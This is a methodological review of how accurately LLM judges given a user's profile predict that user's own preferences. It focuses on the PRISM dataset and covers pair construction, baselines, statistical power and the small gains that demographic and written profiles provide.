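# How well language-model judges given a user's profile predict that user's own preferences

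## What a persona-conditioned judge is and what PRISM records

A persona-conditioned judge is a language model that receives a description of a person, a prompt that the person wrote and two candidate responses, and predicts which response that person would prefer. The method grew out of "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a language model compares answers in place of a human rater. The person may well prefer the response that most people would call worse, so a persona-conditioned judge may have to choose differently from an ordinary LLM judge, which picks the better answer.

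*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compares persona-conditioned judges' predictions with real people's choices. It distinguishes first-person evaluation, in which a system's users give their own preferences, from third-person evaluation, in which an outsider infers those preferences from a description. A persona-conditioned judge is always an outsider, so testing its accuracy requires a record of what the described person actually chose. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, one of the few public datasets with both the descriptions and the choices.

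### One comparison, start to finish

The judge prompt that Dong and colleagues published for PRISM gives the model instructions, then the user's profile, the user's question, assistant A's answer and assistant B's answer. The model must give the letter of the answer this user would most likely prefer, then rate its certainty from 1 to 100. The instructions divide this scale into five bands. A rating of 20 or below means that the profile offers little or no evidence and the choice rests on weak hints, while a rating above 80 means that the profile contains direct, explicit evidence. The rating therefore reflects how much evidence the profile provides about the user's preference, not how good either answer is. The profile holds nine demographic facts: age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion.

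An imagined participant, a married Christian woman of 50 who was born and lives in South Africa and has a degree and a full-time job, asks "Does God exist?", a question that several PRISM participants really asked. Response A gives arguments on both sides and leaves the matter open. Response B is warmer and focuses on what faith gives to believers. The judge picks A as the response she would prefer, with a certainty of 45. Her scores in the dataset are 62 for A and 81 for B, so she chose B and the comparison counts as a miss. Another participant with the same nine facts might have scored the two responses the other way round, and a judge that sees only those facts cannot tell the two people apart.

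Pairwise accuracy is the share of such comparisons in which the judge picks the response the user preferred. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this with an unknown function *R<sub>u</sub>(q, r)*, the value to user *u* of response *r* to prompt *q*. The user's choice between two responses reveals only the sign of *R<sub>u</sub>(q, r₁) − R<sub>u</sub>(q, r₂)*, which is all the judge has to predict. Guessing scores 50%. The measure ignores how strongly the user prefers one response, so an error counts the same whether the user scored the pair 62 and 81 or 10 and 95.

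*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lets its human evaluators answer "neutral" and scores the model on three labels instead of two, so random guessing is right a third of the time. Its accuracies cannot be compared with pairwise accuracies without adjustment.

Accuracy alone is hard to interpret, even with only two outcomes. If one response is a refusal and the other a decent answer, nearly any user will choose the answer, and a model can predict that without a profile. A test therefore needs an unconditioned judge, which is the same model making the same comparison with no information about the user. Ryan and colleagues call theirs "Default" and run it beside a "Demographics" judge that uses the prompt from Dong and colleagues. The unconditioned judge used by He and colleagues, called the "Base Judge", goes through the same procedure as the personalised version, so that only the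 data about the individual differ. The gain is the persona-conditioned judge's accuracy minus the unconditioned judge's, in percentage points.

A user can be described in a written profile, which contains whatever the tester knows about them apart from their choices, such as demographics, a self-description, and stated wishes for how an AI should behave. A profile with only nine demographic facts is thin. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a fuller profile, with each participant's demographics, their own account of their values, and their own instructions for an AI.

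A preference history, by contrast, consists of the user's earlier choices between responses, which the judge receives either as examples or in summary. Ryan and colleagues usually have 5 to 15 such pairs per user, and have a language model write a persona from them. The obstacle they call preference attribution is that a choice alone does not show the reason for it. A user who picked the longer, friendlier and more politically outspoken of two responses may have done so for any of those qualities. Some judge prompts can take either kind of material. The one in *EpiPersona* (2026) has a slot for a "preference profile", takes the whole conversation so far instead of a single question, and requires a short explanation with the choice.

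### Why researchers use such judges

Asking people for their preferences is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and put the approximate cost at £14,850. Ethics approval, interface design and manual annotation were additional. By the time they published, Gemini, Claude 3 and Llama 3 had appeared, but none was in the dataset. A language model can judge a new system's output as soon as it exists. Kirk and colleagues remark that the expense and inconvenience of human research make simulated responses more attractive.

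One use of a persona-conditioned judge is to test personalised models. *POPI* (2025), for example, gives GPT-4o a "ground-truth" description of the user and has it compare candidate outputs. Kirk, Liu and colleagues observe that published work on learning a user's preferences from data typically relies on simulated users of this kind instead of real users.

The other use is making preference data without recruiting anyone. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies routers, programs that decide which of several language models should answer a query. For the personalised part of its benchmark, it attaches a persona to each prompt and has DeepSeek-V3.1 judge answers from that persona's standpoint as a win, a tie or a loss. Those verdicts are used both to train the routers and to test them. This is efficient, but a router trained on a judge's mistaken idea of the user will score well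 when the same judge tests it.

### Real people, invented personas and averages

The *LLMRouter* benchmark also shows why it matters whether a persona describes a real person. When a judge is given an invented persona, a reader can check whether its verdict fits the description, but can't compare it with a real person's choice. Early role-playing tests used invented personas. Dong and colleagues mention the instruction to imagine being a doctor, and note that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about what they like to drink.

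Feng and colleagues then collected choices from real users, which few such projects do. Fifteen people used the system through Slack and produced 234 pairwise records. GMTRouter, a personalised router that had ranked first under the persona judge with 68.78%, fell to sixth with 70.70%, while PersonalizedRouter led with 83.05%. They conclude that personalised routers need validation against real feedback. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only eight sessions were held out for testing, the pool of models was different, and the routers had been retrained on the human data, so the change in ranking cannot be attributed entirely to the judge. EloRouter, which ignores the user and relies on each model's overall rating, finished less than a point behind the leader among real users.

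EloRouter succeeds at a different task, predicting what people in general will like. According to He and colleagues, most language-model judges also have this target, because their developers train and check them against pooled preferences, and a judge that matches the consensus may still not match a given individual. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others chosen at random, so predicting it every time would be wrong more often than right.

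A profile that contains only demographic facts describes everyone who shares them, so the judge's answer is a guess about that group, which the tester then scores against one member. This is a legitimate approach and may work, but a correct answer does not show that the judge has captured anything specific to that person.

### What PRISM contains

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid study participants, between 22 November and 22 December 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries. All of them filled in a survey, and 1,396 then talked to language models, so any test of a judge with this data can include at most 1,396 users.

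The survey supplies the written profile. It covers:

- demographics: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence
- a self-description of the participant's values and guiding principles, 44 words long on average
- a "system string" of about the same length, in which the participant tells an imagined AI how to behave
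- slider ratings of how important various AI behaviours are, such as factuality, creativity or reflecting the participant's values
- familiarity with language models and use of them.

These fields are unlikely to be equally useful to a judge. Nearly everyone wants factuality, fluency and helpfulness, with mean ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100, so those ratings do little to tell users apart. Opinions on whether an AI should reflect the user's values vary far more, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. After each conversation, participants also rated how well their favourite model had done on the same list of qualities, and why they had chosen it. Those answers correlated only weakly with what they had called important in the survey. The PRISM paper suggests that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may be responsible. Whatever the cause, the weak correlation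 is a problem for a judge that relies on stated wishes.

For the second stage, the researchers asked each participant for six conversations, two of each of three types. In *unguided* conversations, participants could raise anything. In *values guided* conversations, they were asked to discuss something important to them or representative of their values, and in *controversy guided* conversations, something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. These instructions markedly affected the topics. Abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict cluster in the controversy guided conversations, relationships, job searches and religion in the values guided ones, and recipes, travel and popular culture in the unguided ones. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two of them rarely rated the same responses.

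Each conversation began with a prompt from the participant and up to four responses, each from a different model in a pool of 21. The participant rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The model with the highest score then stayed for the rest of the conversation. At each later turn it produced two responses, which differed only through random sampling, and the participant rated both. The responses in these later pairs are more alike and their scores are closer, so they make a harder and noisier test than the opening turn. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. To turn these into pairs, a tester has to decide which turns to use and how large a difference in score counts as a preference.

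Participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback at the end of each conversation. A tester should leave this feedback out of the profile when the comparison comes from the same conversation, because it can reveal which response the participant preferred.

### Where the dataset is narrow

PRISM's participants come from 75 countries, but 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, partly because the researchers sought census-representative samples there. Another 4.0% were born in Asia. Of all participants, 64.6% are White and 59.1% are native English speakers, and about 99% of the text is in English. Regional labels can also mislead, because 91 of the 118 participants born in Africa come from South Africa, and 47 of the 50 from the Middle East come from Israel. A judge's accuracy for "African users" would therefore mostly reflect its accuracy for South Africans who do paid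 online studies in English.

The models in PRISM date from 2023, which affects what the recorded choices reflect. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered a response's score, as did stock phrases in which the model says it has no opinions because it is an AI. A judge can spot both without a profile. PRISM can't show how well a judge would do on responses from current models, which may differ in other ways that matter to users.

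A judge can also use response length to predict ratings without knowing anything about the user. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words to keep length from swaying the ratings, but most responses were longer. The average is 89 words and the median 71, and a quarter of responses have 128 or more. Longer responses tended to score higher, but length, formatting and refusals together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

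Finally, the scores are a noisy measure of preference. Placing a response on a fine scale is harder than saying which of two is better, and Kirk and colleagues concede that some participants may have given a bad model a high score because it would be more fun to keep talking to. A tester has to measure separately how consistent each person's judgments are, and one way is to use the 530 participants who returned in 2025 for the PRISM-X experiment.

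## Choosing the comparisons and the baselines

Measured accuracy depends heavily on how a tester turns PRISM's scores into pairs. Dong and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B demographic facts about PRISM users, and it picked the preferred response 72% of the time. Ryan and colleagues gave the newer Llama 3.3 70B the same kind of prompt and measured 54%. The two groups kept very different comparisons, and the newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at the task.

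### Turning scores into pairs

The four scores from a full opening turn give six pairs, but these are not six separate observations of the participant's preferences, because the pairs share scores. If a participant gives 81, 62, 60 and 20, and entered the 20 by mistake, all three pairs that include that response may be wrong. Six independent either-or choices could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking of four responses. Each later turn gives a single pair. PRISM conversations average 3.4 turns, so around 70% of the pairs in a typical conversation come from its opening turn.

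Ryan and colleagues form every possible pair of responses at every turn. Dong and colleagues use only opening turns, which give about 1,000 comparisons. Opening turns are the easier test because the competing models often differ greatly in quality. A tester who mixes them with later turns should also report results for each separately.

A small gap between scores, such as 62 to 60, is weak evidence of a preference, and researchers use different cutoffs. Ryan and colleagues drop pairs with a gap under 10 points. Dong and colleagues count a gap of 10 or less as a tie and leave ties out of their main test. Kirk and colleagues used a threshold of 5 when they ranked the models in PRISM. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a method for following preferences that change over time, is much stricter. It keeps a turn only if the participant scored four responses and the scores span more than 30 points.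 That leaves 5,011 of 27,151 turns, or 18.5%. Most of the loss comes from requiring four responses, because only opening turns can have that many and PRISM has 8,011 of them.

A higher threshold removes pairs on which the user was close to indifferent. This should raise the accuracy of any competent judge, with or without a profile, so accuracies measured under different thresholds are not comparable. A fixed threshold also removes far more pairs for a user who places every response between 70 and 90 than for one who uses the whole scale.

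Dropping ties makes the test cleaner but removes the many cases where the right answer is "no preference". About a fifth of the PRISM comparisons that Dong and colleagues sampled were ties. On a different dataset, annotators in He and colleagues' study answered "neutral" in 31.1% of helpfulness judgments and 43.9% of harmlessness judgments. Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't easily solve this, because the models that Dong and colleagues tested rarely did so.

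The tester must also randomise which response comes first. Language models can favour a response because of its position, and if the preferred response always came first, a judge that always answered "A" would score 100%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a dataset for testing reward models, shuffles its responses for this reason. Running each pair in both orders is better, because a judge that goes by position alone is then right exactly half the time. Dong and colleagues also shuffled the responses, and they removed refusals and any responses written by the same model as the judge, since models tend to prefer their own text.

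If the judge receives a preference history, the test pairs have to come from conversations outside that history. In PRISM, a conversation continues with the model that won the opening turn, so an example from the second turn can reveal which opening response the user preferred. Even without this leak, two turns on the same subject have so much in common that the judge's accuracy may not carry over to a new subject.

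Ryan and colleagues order each user's conversations by time, use the first half as history and the next 20% for tuning, and test on the last 30%. The study by He and colleagues reserves 40 of each annotator's 100 judgments as a pool of examples and tests on the other 60. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) randomly sample the history from the user's earlier turns, and their definition does not exclude earlier turns of the same conversation. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can predict the next turn, but a weaker test of whether it has learned anything lasting about the person.

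### PersonalRewardBench and its three filters

For many PRISM pairs, a judge can predict the user's preference without a profile because, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, the responses often differ so much in quality that the preferred one is evident whatever the persona. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives an example in which a participant asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, answers Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, who held the office at the time, and the participant prefers GPT-4's answer.

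Suppose, as an invented example, that half the pairs in a test are easy and the judge gets 92% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 54%. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 54 = 73%, which seems fair even though the judge barely beats chance on the hard pairs, where taste matters. If a profile then raises accuracy on the hard pairs by 4 points, to 58%, and changes nothing on the easy ones, overall accuracy rises by only 2 points, to 75%.

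Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench to isolate the hard pairs. It draws on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. The PRISM part, "filtered PRISM" for short, contains the data left after three filters.

| Filter | Pairs left | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| The user has at least five pairs | 52,580 | 1,294 |
| The prompt is open to personal taste | 26,663 | 734 |
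| Five model judges do not all agree | 16,705 | 720 or 723 |

The paper gives two figures for the final number of users, but only 723 matches its division into 280 training, 65 validation and 378 test users. The median user has five conversations and 22 pairs. Ryan and colleagues start their count at 68,371, which is PRISM's total of rated responses, not pairs, so it is unclear how many pairs the first filter removed.

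For the taste filter, GPT-4o-mini applied a written guideline built around one question: "Would reasonable users potentially disagree about how this question should be answered?" A request to explain gravity to a five-year-old passes, and "What is 2+2?" fails. Ryan and colleagues labelled 100 examples from Chatbot Arena by hand and raised the model's accuracy from 77% to 83% by choosing good demonstrations for the prompt. If its accuracy is the same on PRISM, about one decision in six is wrong. This filter also removed 560 users, nearly all of those lost, so filtered PRISM over-represents people who ask open questions.

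For the last filter, Ryan and colleagues used five models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B) as ordinary LLM judges and ran each model on every pair in both orders. They removed the pairs on which all five agreed. They reasoned that such a pair is either too obvious to be useful or one where the user picked nonsense, by mistake or on purpose.

Removing the pairs on which all five judges agree pushes model judges' accuracy towards 50%. The five are usually right when they agree, so each loses many correct answers and few errors. The filter removed 37% of the remaining pairs. To illustrate the effect with otherwise invented figures, suppose that one of the five judges had been right on 66 of every 100 pairs, and that the 37 removed included 32 of its correct answers and 5 of its errors. It would then be right on 34 of the 63 pairs left, or 54%, even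 though the judge itself had not changed. Judges outside the five also lose accuracy, to the extent that they find the same pairs easy. An accuracy of 54% on filtered PRISM is therefore not an estimate of how often a judge would be right about an ordinary PRISM conversation.

The filter can also distort the gain. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini helped select the pairs and are among the judges that Ryan and colleagues test on them. A pair can pass the filter just because one of these models made a chance error on it. The same model with a different prompt will not repeat every such error, so almost any change of prompt, including adding a profile, may look like an improvement.

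Disagreement among models also doesn't always reflect taste. Five judges may split because the responses appeal to different people, or because the responses are almost equally good. Near-ties are likely in later turns, and filtered PRISM probably retains many of these noisy pairs, on which no judge could do well. The filter may also have removed some pairs that reflect individual taste. If all five models prefer response A and the user deliberately chooses B, the filter discards the pair as a mistake, though it could be the clearest evidence of individual taste in the dataset. The safest course is to report results on both filtered and unfiltered pairs.

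### What each baseline rules out

Each comparison with a simpler prediction on the same pairs excludes a different explanation for the judge's success.

| Baseline | How it predicts | What beating it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Picks at random | The judge detects something about what people prefer |
| Longer response | Always picks the longer one | Its success is not just a matter of length |
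| Unconditioned judge | Same model, no information about the user | The added material improves prediction |
| Another user's profile | Same model, a stranger's profile | It matters whose profile it is |
| Majority vote | Picks what most other people chose on the same comparison | The judge can predict where a user departs from the consensus |
| Pooled reward model | Picks the response that scores higher in a model trained on everyone's choices | The judge adds to what the population's choices reveal |
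| User's most frequent label | Repeats the answer this user gives most often | The judge responds to the comparison, beyond the user's habits |

The longer-response rule is easy to run, and a tester can extend it to other surface features. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that responses with numbered points or a closing question tended to get higher scores, and those with line breaks lower ones. If a judge can't beat a small model built on such features, its accuracy is not evidence that it understands the user.

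The unconditioned judge, which gets no profile, is the essential baseline. Comparing it with a judge that gets one is fair only if their prompts are otherwise identical, and often they are not. Ryan and colleagues' unconditioned prompt tells the model to speculate about the user's preferences even when it has no information, while their demographic prompt has different wording and a scale for certainty. Any difference between the two judges' results therefore mixes the effect of the demographics with the effects of the other prompt changes. The matched procedure used by He and colleagues avoids this problem.

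A judge can predict a user's choices better with a profile than without one and still use nothing specific to that user. For example, a profile that describes someone who wants clear, accurate and balanced answers would help predict almost anyone's choices. Giving the judge a stranger's profile and scoring its predictions against the original user's choices tests for this. He et al. do this with preference histories, replacing the user's judgments with another annotator's while keeping the model and the number and type of examples fixed.

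A stranger's profile may do fairly well. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the personas their method produced with what PRISM users had said they wanted from an AI. When the largest Llama model wrote the personas, GPT-4o-mini rated them a strong match for the right user 56.1% of the time and for a randomly chosen user about 46% of the time. A stricter control would use the profile of a stranger with the same age group, sex and country as the user. If the judge still does better with the right profile, it is using information beyond those traits.

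Majority vote needs several people to have judged the same two responses. He and colleagues had three annotators for each item and predicted that everyone would choose the majority label. They call this baseline an oracle because it uses human answers that the judge never sees. The majority includes the annotator's own vote, which makes the baseline harder to beat than a majority of other people's votes would be. The baseline is always wrong on items where an annotator departed from the majority, which were 20.2% of the harmlessness set and 23.3% of the helpfulness set. Those items are the most informative part of such a test, because a judge can't get them right by predicting what the group prefers.

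In PRISM, most comparisons have a single rater and therefore no observable majority, because participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, including one in which 14 people asked whether God exists, but those people did not all score the same responses. A tester can recruit new raters for existing pairs or use a substitute for the majority. One simple substitute is to predict that the response from whichever model is more popular overall will win. This works only for opening turns, because in later turns both responses come from the same model.

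The better substitute is a pooled reward model. In *PEBS* (2026), a version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 21,474 PRISM pairs from 1,113 participants and tested on 5,402 pairs from 278 other people. It picked the preferred response 64.0% of the time. Because none of the test users were in the training data, anything the model gets right must come from what people have in common. Ryan and colleagues train their pooled model on everything except the test users' final conversations, so its training data include earlier choices by the same people, though without any indication of who made them.

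When a persona-conditioned judge loses to a pooled reward model, the loss partly reflects the pooled model's familiarity with the dataset. The pooled model has learned from thousands of choices by PRISM participants about 2023 models, while a prompted judge may have seen none. Adding profiles to the pooled model's input doesn't make the comparison fairer, because a model trained only on prompts and responses does worse when its input includes a raw profile. *Personalized RewardBench* leaves profiles out for standard reward models for this reason. Still, someone who only needs accurate predictions has no reason to use a persona-conditioned judge that is less accurate than a pooled model.

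Always predicting the user's most frequent label is an important baseline when there are more than two possible answers, because an annotator who answers "neutral" most of the time is easy to predict without reading anything. He et al. found that their judge, averaged over all its configurations, did not reliably beat this baseline. The baseline is useless in a two-way test with shuffled order, since "A" and "B" have no fixed meaning. The equivalent for PRISM is to predict from a habit in the user's history. For example, if someone chose the longer response in most of their earlier pairs, the baseline predicts the longer one again.

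### Measuring the gain

Written as a formula, the gain is:

gain = accuracy of the persona-conditioned judge − accuracy of the unconditioned judge

A gain of 4 points may be most of what is possible or a small part of it, depending on how predictable the users are. If a person would reverse a quarter of their own choices on a second viewing, no judge can match those choices 100% of the time. The share of the possible gain takes this into account:

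share achieved = (judge − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is usually the user's self-consistency, the rate at which a person's repeated judgments agree. If the persona-conditioned judge scores 58%, the unconditioned judge 54% and the ceiling is 70%, the share of the gap closed is 4/16, or 25%. If the ceiling is really 60%, the share is 4/6, or 67%. So the tester has to measure the ceiling and the judge on the same kind of pairs. A ceiling from easy opening turns would make a judge tested on filtered PRISM look worse than it is. The baseline matters just as much. Against a pooled reward model at 64%, with the ceiling at 70%, the same judge's share is −100%. When the baseline is close to the ceiling, small errors in either can change the share drastically, and the gain in percentage points is the better figure to report.

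### How many comparisons a test needs

Gains of a few points are hard to distinguish from noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts the standard statistics of experiments to language-model tests and recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their averages. For each pair, the tester scores the persona-conditioned judge and the unconditioned judge 1 or 0 and records the difference. The difference is zero when both judges are right or both are wrong, so the shared difficulty of the pairs cancels out.

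When each judge answers once, Miller's formula for the number of pairs reduces to

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × *V* / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest gain worth detecting, and *V* is the variance of the differences. The *z* terms are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size if it exists. Suppose the persona-conditioned judge alone is right on 8% of pairs and the unconditioned judge alone on 7%. They differ in correctness on 15% of pairs, the gain is 1 point, and *V* is almost exactly 0.15. Then

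*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.01² ≈ 11,800 independent pairs

Because *δ* is squared, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,900 pairs and a 4-point gain about 730. If each judge were tested on a separate sample instead, detecting a 1-point difference between two judges with accuracies around 54% would take far more pairs, about 39,000 per judge. The 15% is an assumption, and a tester can replace it with a measured value after running both judges on a few hundred pairs.

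Some of that 15% comes from the judges' own randomness, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the answers. In an example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the variance of a model's average score by a third, and further repeats can bring the total reduction to at most two-thirds. He advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce the noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variance between questions.

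The larger problem is that PRISM pairs are not independent. They cluster within turns, conversations and users, and a profile that misleads the judge about a user will tend to do so across that user's pairs. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. On three standard language-model tests, they were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as standard errors that assume independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

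As a rough estimate, suppose each user contributes 22 pairs, the median in filtered PRISM, and the differences within a user have a correlation of 0.05. The usual approximation multiplies the required number of pairs by 1 + (22 − 1) × 0.05, or 2.05. Detecting a 1-point gain would then take about 24,000 pairs from about 1,100 users. Filtered PRISM has 723 users, and only 378 of them are in the test group.

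The published intervals on filtered PRISM should be interpreted with care for the same reason. Ryan and colleagues report margins of about ±1.7 points for their trained reward models, which is what roughly 3,000 independent pairs would give. Even if the pairs were independent, a test of that size could not reliably detect a gain smaller than about 2 points. The margins for most of the LLM judges are about ±1.25 points, as if there were twice as many pairs, probably because each pair was counted in both orders. Neither margin appears to account for clustering by user.

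Software can handle most of this. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors and required sample sizes. Its quick formula treats the two accuracies as separate samples, so testers with paired data should use its simulation option, which lets them specify the correlation between the judges. The library also corrects for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, a tester who compares one judge with seven baselines, using several kinds of profile, will probably find a statistically significant gain somewhere by chance.

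## What a written profile adds to an unconditioned judge

Persona-conditioned judges looked moderately accurate in the first results on PRISM. Dong and colleagues gave each judge nine demographic facts about the user. GPT-4 picked the user's preferred response in 72.8% of comparisons, Llama 3 70B in 72.2%, Cohere's Command R+ in 72.0% and GPT-3.5 in 65.6%. They considered these rates low because ordinary LLM judges often agree with human raters more than 80% of the time.

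In an appendix, Dong and colleagues report that the unconditioned judge was 68.5% accurate, so adding the profile raised accuracy by 4.3 points. GPT-4 therefore gained 18.5 of its 22.8 points above chance without any information about the user.

Even the 4.3-point gain is uncertain. The appendix attributes both figures to Command R+, but 72.8% is GPT-4's accuracy, and the with-profile figures for the other datasets in the same table also match GPT-4's. If only the no-profile run came from Command R+, the gain for the same model is 72.0 − 68.5 = 3.5 points. The sample was also small and was not random, since it used the first 1,000 pairs in the file. If the two runs differ in correctness on 15% to 25% of pairs, the 95% margin on the gain is between ±2.4 and ±3.1 points, without accounting for clustering by user.

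### Where the 73% comes from

Dong and colleagues also gave the judge only part of the profile. They split the results into two groups by the judge's stated certainty, and combining the groups gives GPT-4's overall accuracy. The preprint and the later conference version contain different single-fact tests.

| Profile given to GPT-4 | Version | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine facts | Both | 720 of 991 | 72.7% |
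| Education, location and ethnicity | Both | 698 of 988 | 70.6% |
| Religion only | Preprint | 723 of 995 | 72.7% |
| Ethnicity only | Published | 500 of 818 | 61.1% |
| Education only | Published | 514 of 860 | 59.8% |
| Location only | Published | 500 of 853 | 58.6% |

In the preprint, religion alone did as well as all nine facts, and better than three facts that Dong and colleagues had picked as more important. Someone's religion seems unlikely to reveal that much about which recipe or travel tip they will like. Dong and colleagues attribute the result to large quality gaps between the responses. If they are right, most of the 73% reflects GPT-4's ability to recognise a better answer. The 4.3-point gain may also come from the change of prompt rather than the profile's contents, if one barely relevant fact is enough to produce all of it.

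Other work on PRISM supports the idea that quality matters a great deal. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that participants gave the responses they chose an average score of 81.7, against 54.1 for the rest, though strong personal taste could also produce a gap that large. A regression on 29,347 opening-turn responses in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is stronger evidence. Which model wrote a response and where it appeared on the screen together explain 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation, so some models did better than others with most people.

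The published version of the test suggests the opposite. Dong and colleagues dropped the religion result and added three other single facts. GPT-4 scored around 60% with each of them, and Command R+ fell to between 51% and 53%, close to guessing. Taken at face value, these results would mean the profile matters a lot and that a judge needs several facts before it can use any of them.

But they are hard to reconcile with the no-profile run. A judge that scores 68.5% with no information should not drop to 60% when given the user's education, and if the preferred response is evident from its quality, Command R+ should not be near chance. The single-fact runs also cover 130 to 170 fewer pairs, but that can't fully explain the drop, because GPT-4's accuracy would have been only 64% to 68% even if it had been right on every missing pair. Something else about those runs probably differed, and neither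 version of the test is a sound basis for deciding which facts to put in a profile. The comparison of 68.5% with 72.8% is better evidence, with the reservations above.

### Demographics on the harder pairs

If a profile adds little when one response is obviously better, it should help more once those pairs are removed. This can be tested on filtered PRISM, where two groups have run judges with and without demographics. Ryan and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two sizes in 2026.

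| Judge | No profile | With demographics | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 55.0% | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 54.1% | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 53.9% | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2026 rerun) | 52.0% | 53.0% | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2026 rerun) | 54.0% | 54.2% | +0.2 |

Only the 3B model's gain is clearly larger than the reported margins of about ±1.25 points on each accuracy. That gain is also the least likely to reflect real use of the profile. A larger model should be better at the subtle task of inferring a person's taste in responses from their age, country and religion, but the gain shrinks as the model grows, and the smallest of the three models is the most accurate when given demographics.

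A more ordinary explanation is that the prompts differ. In the unconditioned run, Ryan and colleagues ask the model to reason step by step before it chooses, while the demographic prompt that Dong and colleagues published asks for the answer straight away. Reasoning may well lead a 3B model to abandon a correct initial choice, in which case part of the 3.3 points comes from dropping the reasoning. Running the demographic prompt with an empty profile would show whether it does.

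The rerun gives some idea of how much the prompt matters. When Zhang and colleagues added only an instruction to reason, with no information about the user, the 8B model's score rose from 52.0% to 52.6%. With demographics, it reached 53.0%, only 0.4 points higher. Their standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.9 points and come from repeating each run five times, so they reflect the model's randomness but not how much the results depend on which users are in the test.

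The 70B results are the most informative. Both 70B models helped select the pairs for filtered PRISM, which should make almost any change to their prompts look better than it is. Even so, adding demographics changed their scores by −0.5 and +0.2 points. For a large model on these pairs, the best estimate of the gain from demographics is close to zero.

### What o3 gained from each part of the profile

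PRISM users also wrote descriptions of themselves and of how they wanted an AI to behave, which ought to be more useful than their age or marital status. Zhang and colleagues tested these descriptions separately in a preliminary experiment, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge.

| What o3 received | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 62.4% | |
| Self-description | 63.2% | +0.8 |
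| Demographics | 63.3% | +0.9 |
| Weighted criteria, such as factuality 98, creativity 9 | 63.6% | +1.2 |
| Persona that o3 itself inferred | 64.0% | +1.6 |
| Stated wishes for the AI | 64.2% | +1.8 |
| Persona, wishes and criteria together | 66.2% | +3.8 |

The order is plausible because a user who writes that the AI should "produce only truthful or factual content" is describing the responses they want, whereas if a user writes that they value honesty in business, the judge must infer which responses they would prefer.

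But the differences are small, and the paper reports only averages over five runs, with no margins of error. The test set is described as 15% of PRISM, but the paper doesn't give the number of pairs. The sample was probably not filtered, because o3 with no user information scores 62.4% here and 56.3% on filtered PRISM. If it was 15% of the 52,580 pairs from users with at least five pairs, it contained about 7,900. If the judge was right with one prompt and wrong with the other on 15% of those, the margin of error on a gain would be about ±0.9 points, or ±1.2 with a modest allowance for clustering. The gains from demographics and self-description would then be indistinguishable from zero, and the gain from stated wishes would be somewhat above zero.

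It is also unclear what o3 was given. Zhang and colleagues write that they appended each description to the original prompt, but their printed templates for the self-description, demographics and wishes also include a slot for examples of the user's past choices. If they filled that slot in this experiment, the gains in the table reflect both the profile and a preference history, and the profile's own contribution is even smaller.

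Two of the rows go beyond a written profile. The persona is o3's inference, which the paper elsewhere describes as coming from the user's interaction history. The weighted criteria appear to be the ratings that PRISM users gave after a conversation to explain their choice, not the priorities they stated in the survey beforehand. A company that asks new users to fill in a form would have neither. The closest estimate of what a form could provide is therefore the 1.8-point gain from stated wishes, not the 3.8-point gain from the combination.

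### A larger test without a language model

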